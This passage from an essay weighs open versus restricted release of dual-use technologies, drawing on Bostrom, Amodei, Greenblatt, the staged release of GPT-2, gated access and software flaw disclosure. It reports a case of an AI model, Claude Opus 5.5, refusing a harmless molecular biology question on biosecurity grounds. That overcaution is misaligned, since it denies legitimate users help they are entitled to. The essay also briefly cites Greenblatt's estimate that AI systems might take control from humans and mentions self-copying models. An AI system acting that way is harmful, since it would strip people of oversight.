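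Bostrom also doubts that reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives would help much. Nobody knows whether destroying civilization with a future technology would take one attacker or thousands. Halving the number of attackers helps only if it leaves fewer than the number required, so he estimates that it would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. By the same reasoning, restricting access would make a large difference only if it reduced the number of potential attackers by a large factor.

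Even so, he calls censorship a stopgap at best. To deal with a real black ball, governments would need to be able to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that software monitors for suspicious behavior. He says little about the drawbacks of this system, and he treats the existence of a black ball as an open question.

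If Bostrom is right, restricting a release mainly causes delay, which can still be worthwhile if people use the time to build defenses. Esvelt's 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend* similarly recommends slowing the spread of the means to cause pandemics while building systems that detect outbreaks and prevent nearly all infections. It forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information they needed to start a pandemic alone. If that meant 30,000 people, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of doing so, the risk would be about 3% a year. The forecast is uncertain because it depends on how much skill the work still demands.

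### Why one release is enough

A decision to withhold something lasts only as long as everyone who could publish it agrees. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this biases the outcome toward release even when everyone means well.

In one model, several scientists each estimate whether publishing a result would do more good than harm, and each publishes if their estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If publication would in fact be harmful by an amount equal to the typical error (one standard deviation), each scientist has a 16% chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N scientists makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four scientists and 58% for five.

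Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgment suggests, and that this reluctance should increase with the size of the group. They could pool their information, defer to the group, or demand a larger expected benefit before publishing. In one version of the model, a scientist in a group of four should publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation.

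Physicists faced this problem in 1939. Experiments early that year indicated that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and those neutrons might split more atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb, and he urged colleagues in several countries to withhold their results. Some agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. American physicists then gave up and published as well.

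Another attempt in 1940 went better. American physicists set up a committee to screen papers on fission before journals printed them, and most authors cooperated. Szilard and Enrico Fermi also withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had obtained a discouraging result for graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead. It is unclear how much the American measurement would have helped them.

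The 1939 effort failed even though only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments and many of the physicists knew one another. A voluntary agreement among competing companies in several countries would probably be harder to keep. But the 1940 effort suggests that secrecy can work when the people who hold the results have a strong common reason to cooperate, as they did in wartime.

### Amodei's position on open-weight models

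Anthropic's refusal to sign the open letter of July 2026 led some people to say that it wanted open-weight models banned. Dario Amodei replied in a July 27 post published by Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main concern in the post is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they may not do what their developers intend. With these risks, he thinks open weights may be more dangerous than closed ones because they are hard to safeguard,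 monitor or withdraw. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that biology will have "a strong attacker-defender asymmetry". Capable models may let people use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while defense would take years even in the best case, which he compares to Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

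Amodei treats this as a question for tests to settle. He proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any model, open or closed, that is above a certain capability level. He also supports tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one. He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

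Amodei takes the argument for restriction seriously but is more moderate than Joy, making any restriction depend on what a particular model can do. Amodei does not say how dangerous a model would have to prove in testing before its developer had to keep the weights private, and people who agree on testing could still disagree sharply about that.

Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, have accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Cheap open-weight rivals could undercut the closed models Anthropic sells. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. The measures he does support could also benefit Anthropic, since limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors.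 Mandatory tests, however, would apply to Anthropic's own models. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence about biology. Bostrom and Esvelt had raised similar fears years earlier, which helps Amodei's case somewhat.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a project in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) to map how malicious actors could get AI capabilities and then assess whether existing arms-control and non-proliferation rules could reduce the risk. Lopez Conte (2026) writes in UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that the risk of open-source AI spreading to malicious groups is growing and that policy has not kept up.

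*Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. This stricter rule reverses the burden of proof in NTIA's 2024 report. There is so little evidence on marginal risk that whoever bears the burden will often fail to meet it. Because an open release can't be undone, there is a case for putting the burden on the developer, at least for models that might enable mass harm. For ordinary models, the same rule would delay a great deal of useful work while preventing only small harms.

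### Mistakes by those who withhold

People who decide to withhold a technology can also be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues note that their model also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block an action. If five reviewers can each veto a beneficial release, and their errors are like those of the five scientists, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it. Giving many cautious reviewers a veto can therefore bias decisions as much as letting many scientists publish independently. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that acting alone is mostly beneficial.

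The experience of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how hard these judgments are. In 1939, he realized that fission could lead to an extraordinarily powerful explosion and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues in Britain because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

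The people who decide what to restrict may also have interests of their own. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people inside a culture of secrecy gain status from their access to secrets. That status gives them a personal reason to think publication would be dangerous.

Still, wrongly releasing a technology can do far more harm than wrongly withholding it. Suppose a technology would save 10,000 lives a year. Withholding it for ten years would lead to 100,000 deaths. If releasing it would cause a pandemic that kills ten million people, the death toll would be a hundred times higher. Withholding it would then be right only if the chance of that pandemic over the ten years were above 1%. Few people could know such a probability to within a factor of ten.

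### Secrecy and slower defenses

Withholding information can also leave defenders unprepared. In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, Szilard's colleagues have little reason to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, but explaining it spreads the knowledge further. Anyone who wants vaccine makers to prepare for a new threat has the same problem.

Attempts to suppress information sometimes backfire, too. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He adds that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge.

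*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises researchers to consider how much new information would help both good and bad actors, and then to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. A researcher might, for instance, tell vaccine developers about a weakness in existing vaccines without publishing it. This works when a few known organizations provide the defense, but much less well when millions of people have to protect themselves, because nobody can warn them all privately.

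### Joy's forecasts

Joy gave dates for some of his warnings. He expected molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, to become enormously lucrative by about 2010. He also thought the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", machines that build products molecule by molecule, was quite likely by 2020. Neither happened. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. That date has not arrived, but recent progress in AI makes it look more reasonable than the other two.

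These failures count against relinquishment in particular. If governments had halted nanotechnology research in 2000, they would have given up its benefits to avoid a danger that was not imminent. The failures are weaker evidence against restricting the release of something that already exists, because people can test a finished technology instead of relying on a forecast.

Joy's fears about genetics have held up better. In 2016, scientists rebuilt horsepox, which is harmless to humans, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, according to MIT News. They needed no rare materials or government weapons program. But they were trained scientists, whereas Joy had predicted that knowledge alone would be enough.

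## The case for judging each release by its effects

The argument for openness applies to technologies whose misuse does limited damage, and the argument for restriction applies to those that let one person do enormous damage. On the third view, deciding whether to share a technology means working out which argument applies to the particular release. Its dual-use character is a reason to look at it closely, but the decision depends on what attackers would gain, what defenders would gain, and what both could get elsewhere.

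Someone who holds this view can favor open release in one case and secrecy in another without contradiction. But they have to estimate much more than the other two camps do, and most objections to the view are about whether anyone can make those estimates.

### What attackers and defenders gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a piece of research will increase or reduce misuse on balance. They leave out general benefits such as economic growth, so research that would increase misuse may still be worth publishing.

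How much a release helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers, and on whether they can use it. To use it, they have to notice the research, understand it and have everything else the attack requires, which may be very little or may include a laboratory and years of training. Research meant for defense can help them too, since a description of a detection system may show how to evade it.

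Skilled attackers can use more research than unskilled ones, but they also need it less. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to give the most help to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers publish. A new insight helps skilled teams that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could write it themselves from the paper. Model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. A developer who publishes a paper but keeps the weights therefore withholds help from attackers without the money to train the model, even if well-funded ones can rebuild it.

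The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may already know about a danger or be unable to act on a warning. For defenders, it also matters how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. The last two factors vary a great deal between fields.

| What someone publishes | Is there a good defense? | How does the defense spread? |
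|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or a single change to a website |
| A way to make a new virus | Sometimes; for HIV there was still no vaccine in 2020 | Vaccination, person by person |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the master-key system | By hand, building by building |
| A uranium enrichment method, in the 1960s | No adequate defense against nuclear bombs | Does not arise |

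In the master-key case, Matt Blaze published the method in 2003, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal, but locks can't be fixed with a software update.

#### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. They exclude an argument researchers often make, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Their position conflicts with the marginal-risk test, which subtracts whatever harm would have happened without the release.

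The conflict is smaller if we separate what is already public from what people expect to become public. Nobody can undo an earlier publication, so it makes sense to count it when judging a new release. An expected publication is different, because five laboratories that each expect the others to publish may all publish for that reason alone. Still, some competitors will ignore any norm the field adopts, and a laboratory that expects one of them to publish may be right.

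#### The factors in use

Researchers already apply this kind of reasoning to their own work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. The researchers decided to publish because companies already sell such manipulation, because defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and because nobody can judge the severity of the problem without evidence. They withheld the templates for generating manipulative content, which would have helped unskilled attackers most. The decision looks sensible, though the researchers had an interest in publishing.

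### Why software flaws are a poor guide to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during a dispute over programs that generate text. Several teams had justified releasing such programs with arguments from computer security, namely that attackers could build their own, that knowledge of an attack helps people prepare for it, and that secrecy protects nobody for long. A University of Washington team released Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly for these reasons.

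The arguments for open sharing often hold for software flaws because a patch is easy to make and removes the flaw completely. Many misuses of AI instead exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognizing people by voice, which is too useful to give up.

Software that detects AI output is only a partial answer. When the Grover team discarded the fake articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring telephone calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real people.

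Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is a concern, and more often than in computer security. This does not mean that AI research should be secret, since they set aside most of its benefits. Their reasoning also applies less well to AI that finds software flaws, because those flaws can be patched.

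### Two technologies with the same users

The verdict on a release can depend heavily on the worst case. In an invented example, two technologies each have a million users, of whom 0.1%, or 1,000, are malicious. With either technology, every thousand well-meaning users together save one life a year, for a total of 999 lives.

With the bounded technology, each of the 1,000 misusers kills an average of 0.1 people a year, and none can kill more than a few. An open release therefore leads to 100 deaths a year but saves 999 lives, a net gain of 899. With the catastrophic technology, each misuser has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, about 9,000 more than the number of lives saved. Judged by its effects, only the bounded technology should be openly released, even though both technologies have the same benefits and the same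 share of malicious users.

Some people would get the technology even without an open release. A fair comparison of the release's harms and benefits leaves out both the harm and the good those people would do anyway.

| Who would get the technology anyway | Bounded: net lives saved per year by open release | Catastrophic: net lives saved per year by open release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +899 | −9,001 |
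| 90% of all users | +90 | −900 |
| 95% of misusers, no well-meaning users | +994 | +499 |
| 95% of well-meaning users, no misusers | −50 | −9,950 |

If the same share of misusers and other users would get the technology anyway, releasing it does proportionally less harm and less good, so the decision stays the same. "They would get it anyway" is therefore an argument for release only if it is true of a larger share of misusers than of everyone else. That may well be so when criminals can buy or steal something that law-abiding people would not. The reverse is true when a gated service already reaches nearly all the well-meaning users. Opening the technology to everyone then adds all of the harm but only a twentieth of the benefit, and even the bounded technology causes slightly more deaths than it prevents.

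If nobody would get the technology without the release, a tenfold error in the estimated harm is enough to reverse either verdict. People would notice such an error within a year or two for the bounded technology, because they could count the deaths. The catastrophic technology would cause a disaster only about once in a thousand years, so decades without one would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

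### Expected value and unknown probabilities

The philosopher Thomas Douglas describes the general method behind such calculations in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013). A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, combines them into possible states of the world, and estimates how good and how likely each state is. They then multiply each state's value by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

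Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to try to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average it would save 2,500 lives and end 5,000, so the scientist should not go ahead. If the chance of an attack were 2.5%, the project would break even, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish 5% from 2.5%.

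Real decisions have more options, such as publishing only part of the work, and someone else may make the discovery, so the scientist exchanges one gamble for another. Douglas considers six criticisms of the method:

- no single scale may capture everything that matters;
- the probabilities and values are uncertain;
- the people estimating them are biased;
- the calculation takes time, money and expertise;
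- it may be reasonable to prefer a safe option to a risky one with the same expected value;
- a scientist may be less responsible for an attack that someone else commits than for a cure the scientist intended.

He does not say whether these criticisms succeed. He argues that even if they do, expected value still serves as an imperfect indicator of what to do, a standard for judging simpler rules, and a default that people should depart from only with good reason. One simple rule would be to ignore misuse unless there is a clear and present risk of it, and to calculate expected value only in hard cases.

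Uncertainty about the probabilities seems the most damaging of the six. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred is barely an indicator. The method is more useful in reverse, to find the probability at which the verdict changes. For the catastrophic technology, that probability is about one in ten million per misuser per year. Even a long record without an attack cannot show that the true rate is lower, because it rules out only much higher rates. Someone who favors release would therefore need another kind of evidence, for example that hardly any misusers have the necessary skill.

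Sometimes there is no such evidence either. The decision then depends on whether the developer must show that a release is safe or its critics must show that it is dangerous, which the other two views disagree about. Judging by effects therefore leaves some of the most dangerous cases undecided, though it settles many ordinary ones.

### Regulators who calculate

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that governments may censor research in extreme cases, such as the discovery of an easy way to make a pathogen like smallpox. But they object to letting a regulator censor research whenever, by its own estimate, the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. They do not name Douglas, but their objection would apply to a regulator who used his method without the qualifications he attaches to it.

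Critics expect an agency that decides which research can be shared to censor too much. Officials have reason to overestimate harms and underestimate benefits, because people will blame the agency if research it allowed leads to a disaster, but nobody will thank it if the research leads to a cure years later. Researchers who cannot predict the agency's judgments will also avoid harmless projects that it might consider dangerous. Officials can also use claims of danger as a pretext for suppressing research. Evans and colleagues cite officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried to suppress data on climate change in 2003.

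They propose three remedies, which they borrow from the theory of free speech:

- *Independence.* The people who restrict research should not answer to an agency with a stake in the outcome. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health, which funded experiments that made pathogens more dangerous, dismissed the founding members of the board that advised on such research.
- *A stricter test for harsher measures.* American courts allow the government to restrict speech because of its content only if the restriction serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to it and is the least restrictive means available. Evans and colleagues would apply a similar test to censoring research.
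- *Limits on what counts as a danger.* Following the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, they distinguish bomb-making instructions from speech that advocates revolution. Both may lead to violence, but people can accept a ban on the instructions without letting the government decide what they may believe. By the same reasoning, a government could suppress a method for making a pandemic virus but not research that is politically inconvenient.

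A temporary restriction would pass the test more easily than a permanent one. After researchers discovered what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin, they kept its genetic sequence private until they knew that an existing antitoxin worked against it, then published it in 2015.

These remedies would make abuse harder, but an agency would still have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is before it could call its interest compelling. The argument about incentives also applies, in the opposite direction, to researchers and companies that judge their own releases, because they get the credit or revenue from publishing while strangers bear most of the harm. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this about scientists, whose careers depend on publication. Regulators who weigh the effects of a release are therefore likely to lean toward restriction, and developers toward release.

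### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Soon afterward, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to work out what would happen if models with that ability had open weights.

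Greenblatt estimates that such releases would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had this capability. Nearly all of the deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a larger increase or some far deadlier pandemics. He calls his estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. A commenter on the post put the average toll of epidemics since 1900 at the equivalent of 2.4 million deaths a year in today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would be an increase of about 4%.

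If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, so on those grounds alone he would consider the releases harmful.

But Greenblatt also thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans, and that AI may kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies alter models and study their inner workings, which could help make later systems safer. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from open-weight releases. Even so, he declines to campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also advises people who worry most about an AI takeover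 not to campaign against the releases.

The conclusion depends on an effect that nobody can measure. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open releases would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. A reader who shares Greenblatt's fears may find such a small reduction easy to believe, but a small increase is just as believable because, as he admits, open weights could also help people build more powerful systems sooner. Readers who think a takeover is unlikely have little reason to accept the deaths from open releases.

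Greenblatt says what would change his mind about open release. He would probably oppose it for models that could speed up AI research by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate bioweapons research. Better access to closed models for safety researchers would also weaken the case for open weights. He thinks that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the bioweapons risk to a half or a third, and that much stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA could eliminate most of it at this level of ability. Both measures would be worthwhile whether or not his larger argument is right.

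### Staged release and GPT-2

A developer who cannot estimate the effects of a release can sometimes release part of a technology and observe the effects. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine months that followed.

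| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released, in parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI studied possible misuse and gave four outside research groups access to larger versions. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two scores made the company more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

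By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found some talk of misuse on public forums, mostly from people with little technical skill, but it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University had published their own version of GPT-2, and other groups had released larger models. OpenAI said it finished its staged release partly to give others a complete example.

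According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

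The outcome shows that a company can collect useful evidence between stages, and that a delay is worth less once others can copy the work. It doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, because GPT-2 may never have been dangerous. Staging can also miss the risks of later models. Critics of OpenAI's caution had objected that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but later models soon began to fix that. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing the family of models that a line of research will lead to, not just the weaknesses of the current model.

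A staged release can also fail between stages. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service, planning to release the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Gates and tiers

Staged release delays access for everyone, whereas gated release gives access only to some people. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would give vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, for work on biodefense and pandemic preparedness. A similar arrangement for security staff would have helped Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026, when closed models refused to analyze an attack.

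*Beyond the Binary* proposes to match access to risk:

- anyone may download most models;
- only credentialed researchers may download a model that exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value;
- researchers may experiment with some models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights;
- the developer does not release a model at all if no arrangement is safe enough.

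The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and outside experts. Its weakest tier is credentialed downloads, because a single leak would make the model available to everyone. A sandbox avoids this risk, but it may not allow research that requires altering a model's weights, which is one of the main benefits Greenblatt sees in open release.

In the example of the catastrophic technology, if a gate admits half of the well-meaning users, and that half saves about 500 lives a year, it has to keep out at least 95% of the misusers to do more good than harm. For the bounded technology, an open release would be better than any such gate, because it would save 899 lives and the gate would save at most 500.

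#### Who chooses

At present, the developer usually decides whom to trust with access, so researchers may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. This would help, but someone would have to appoint the board, and many people qualified to sit on it have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access.

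A developer who publishes weights also decides whom to trust, by choosing to trust everyone on behalf of people who had no say and may suffer from misuse. The objection is therefore not a reason to prefer open release.

Access restrictions also block legitimate users. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about removing human cells from patient samples before genetic analysis. Its predecessor and all four open-weight models in the test answered, and the molecular biologist who wrote the question gave the best open-weight reports 85%. A single harmless question is a very small test, and it doesn't show how the models handle dangerous requests. But the refusal wasted a legitimate user's time and would not have stopped anyone willing to use a different model.

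#### Who can afford to enter

A large university or company can handle applications, security requirements and fees more easily than a small laboratory. Evans and colleagues cite an earlier complaint of this kind, that secrecy held back the civilian nuclear power industry because only people in national security work, or firms large enough to afford the clearances, could get the information.

Subsidies can solve part of the problem. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for eligible academic laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). This helps with the price, but laboratories still have to qualify, and the company that controls access also decides who receives the subsidy. Public funding and an independent appeal would be fairer, at least for tools that many researchers come to need. Without these measures, a laboratory that fails to qualify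 has to rely on open-weight models, which are a reasonable substitute only while they are nearly as good.

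## Does disclosure help defenders more than attackers in computer security?

Advocates of openness often cite software flaws, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do things the computer's owner never allowed. They use this example because, once a programmer has corrected a flaw, the software's maker can copy the patch to every user at almost no cost. If publishing flaws gets them patched sooner, it may be worth giving attackers some help.

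Attackers can read about a flaw the day it is published, while defenders still have to write, test and install a patch. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on how much publication speeds up repairs and how likely attackers were to find the flaw themselves.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

A researcher who finds a software flaw can keep it secret, perhaps telling only the software's maker, or publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two, and the conventional deadline is 90 days, according to CyberScoop.

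Keeping flaws secret works badly when a product's maker would rather not fix them. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, wrote that companies often kept quiet about flaws and released patches only when forced to by something like television publicity. An older study had found that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. Enforcing silence can also backfire. In February 2003, Citibank obtained a court order against reporting flaws in cash machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial. The researchers had rushed out a technical report on the flaws just before the hearing, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

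Full disclosure puts the most pressure on the maker, but it leaves every user exposed until a patch is ready. Telling the maker first and setting a deadline for publication keeps much of that pressure and gives the maker time to work on a patch, but it doesn't always work. Anderson recalled one company that spent its whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Other companies told their customers that the published attacks were "not important", so the customers did nothing.

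### Anderson's symmetry argument

Anderson wrote mainly about a broader kind of openness, publishing a program's source code. Supporters of open-source software say that more readers will find more flaws, while opponents reply that attackers can read the code too. Anderson argued that both are right and that, under ideal conditions, publishing the code helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument starts from a standard model of how software improves with testing. A flaw that has a small chance ε of turning up in any given hour survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−εt). Testers therefore find the obvious flaws early and are left with obscure ones. Adding up all the flaws that remain, the chance of running into one in the next hour is roughly

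E ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

Now suppose that the maker hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the maker's testers had already worked for t hours with the code in front of them, attackers without it would find flaws at a rate of only K/(λt). But if the testers also had to work without the code, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours would have otherwise. The rate is then

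E ≈ K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t

which is the same as for open software.

For example, suppose K = 1, λ = 5 and the testers spend 10,000 hours. If the code is open, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If it is closed, the testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours with the code, so someone who had the code could find a flaw in 2,000 hours. An attacker without the code is five times slower, and so also needs 10,000 hours.

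An obvious objection is that a company's own programmers can always see the code. Anderson replied that outside testers, who can't see it, may number in the tens of thousands and soon contribute far more than the few dozen people inside. His reply was more convincing when people did most of the testing. A company can now use AI models to test its own source code on a large scale. This should favor closed software if its owner makes the effort, unless AI also makes it easy to work out the source code from the finished program.

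### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's theorem assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that people find them at random and that the maker fixes each one immediately. Anderson did not think real software met these conditions. He compared his theorem to the economic result that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. Real auctions differ enormously, and economists use that result to decide which differences to examine.

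The least realistic assumption is that flaws are repaired immediately. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch. Many customers delay installing patches, sometimes for good reason, because an update can stop a critical system from working.

Publishing one flaw can lead people to find related ones. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. But defenders can also benefit when flaws are related, because they may be able to build one tool that stops all of them.

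Attackers have a more basic advantage because they need only one flaw. Anderson imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who can use any of them will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find and fix about 1,000 flaws, so there is only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

The formula also predicts that widely used software will be much more reliable, since more users do more testing. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as the open-source system GNU/Linux, yet people were reporting about 50 security flaws a year in each. Anderson inferred that open-source software was compensating for having fewer users through better code or more effective testing. This inference is hard to confirm because the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look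 for them.

Anderson also discussed a "disturbing argument" by the researcher Eric Rescorla. If a program has a huge number of unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes it harder to attack. But publishing that flaw makes every unpatched copy easy to attack. Disclosure could then do more harm than good even if each patch works perfectly. The argument is weaker if attackers would soon have found the same flaw anyway, or if publication makes patches arrive much sooner. Researchers have tried to measure both effects.

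### Whether publicity speeds up patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined data from CERT/CC, an organization that passes reports of flaws to software makers, and the security website SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. Open-source software makers patched faster than closed-source ones, and companies patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones. Companies also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, so a trusted go-between may also speed up patching.

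This is the best evidence that disclosure changes what companies do, but it is old and not conclusive. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software research, plotted these researchers' data from 2001 to 2003. The plot did not support the popular belief that companies fix publicly disclosed flaws faster than privately reported ones. That could be because researchers tend to report the most serious flaws privately and companies hurry to fix those. A simple plot cannot separate the effects of publicity and severity, and a statistical model can do so only if its measure of severity is accurate.

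Even if the 29 days are right, they benefit only users who would otherwise have been attacked in that time. Instant disclosure also exposes all other users until the patch arrives. The finding is therefore a better argument for disclosure deadlines than for immediate publication.

### How often two people find the same flaw

U.S. officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government knows of or keep it secret for spying and police work. The decision depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Two research groups published estimates of that likelihood in 2017.

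*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examines a collection of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. It focuses on "zero-day" flaws, those that the software's maker does not yet know about. These flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before someone discovered them and made them public, while developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

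In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the public records of four software projects for flaws that at least two parties had reported.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Zero-days with exploits, 2002 to 2016 | More than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
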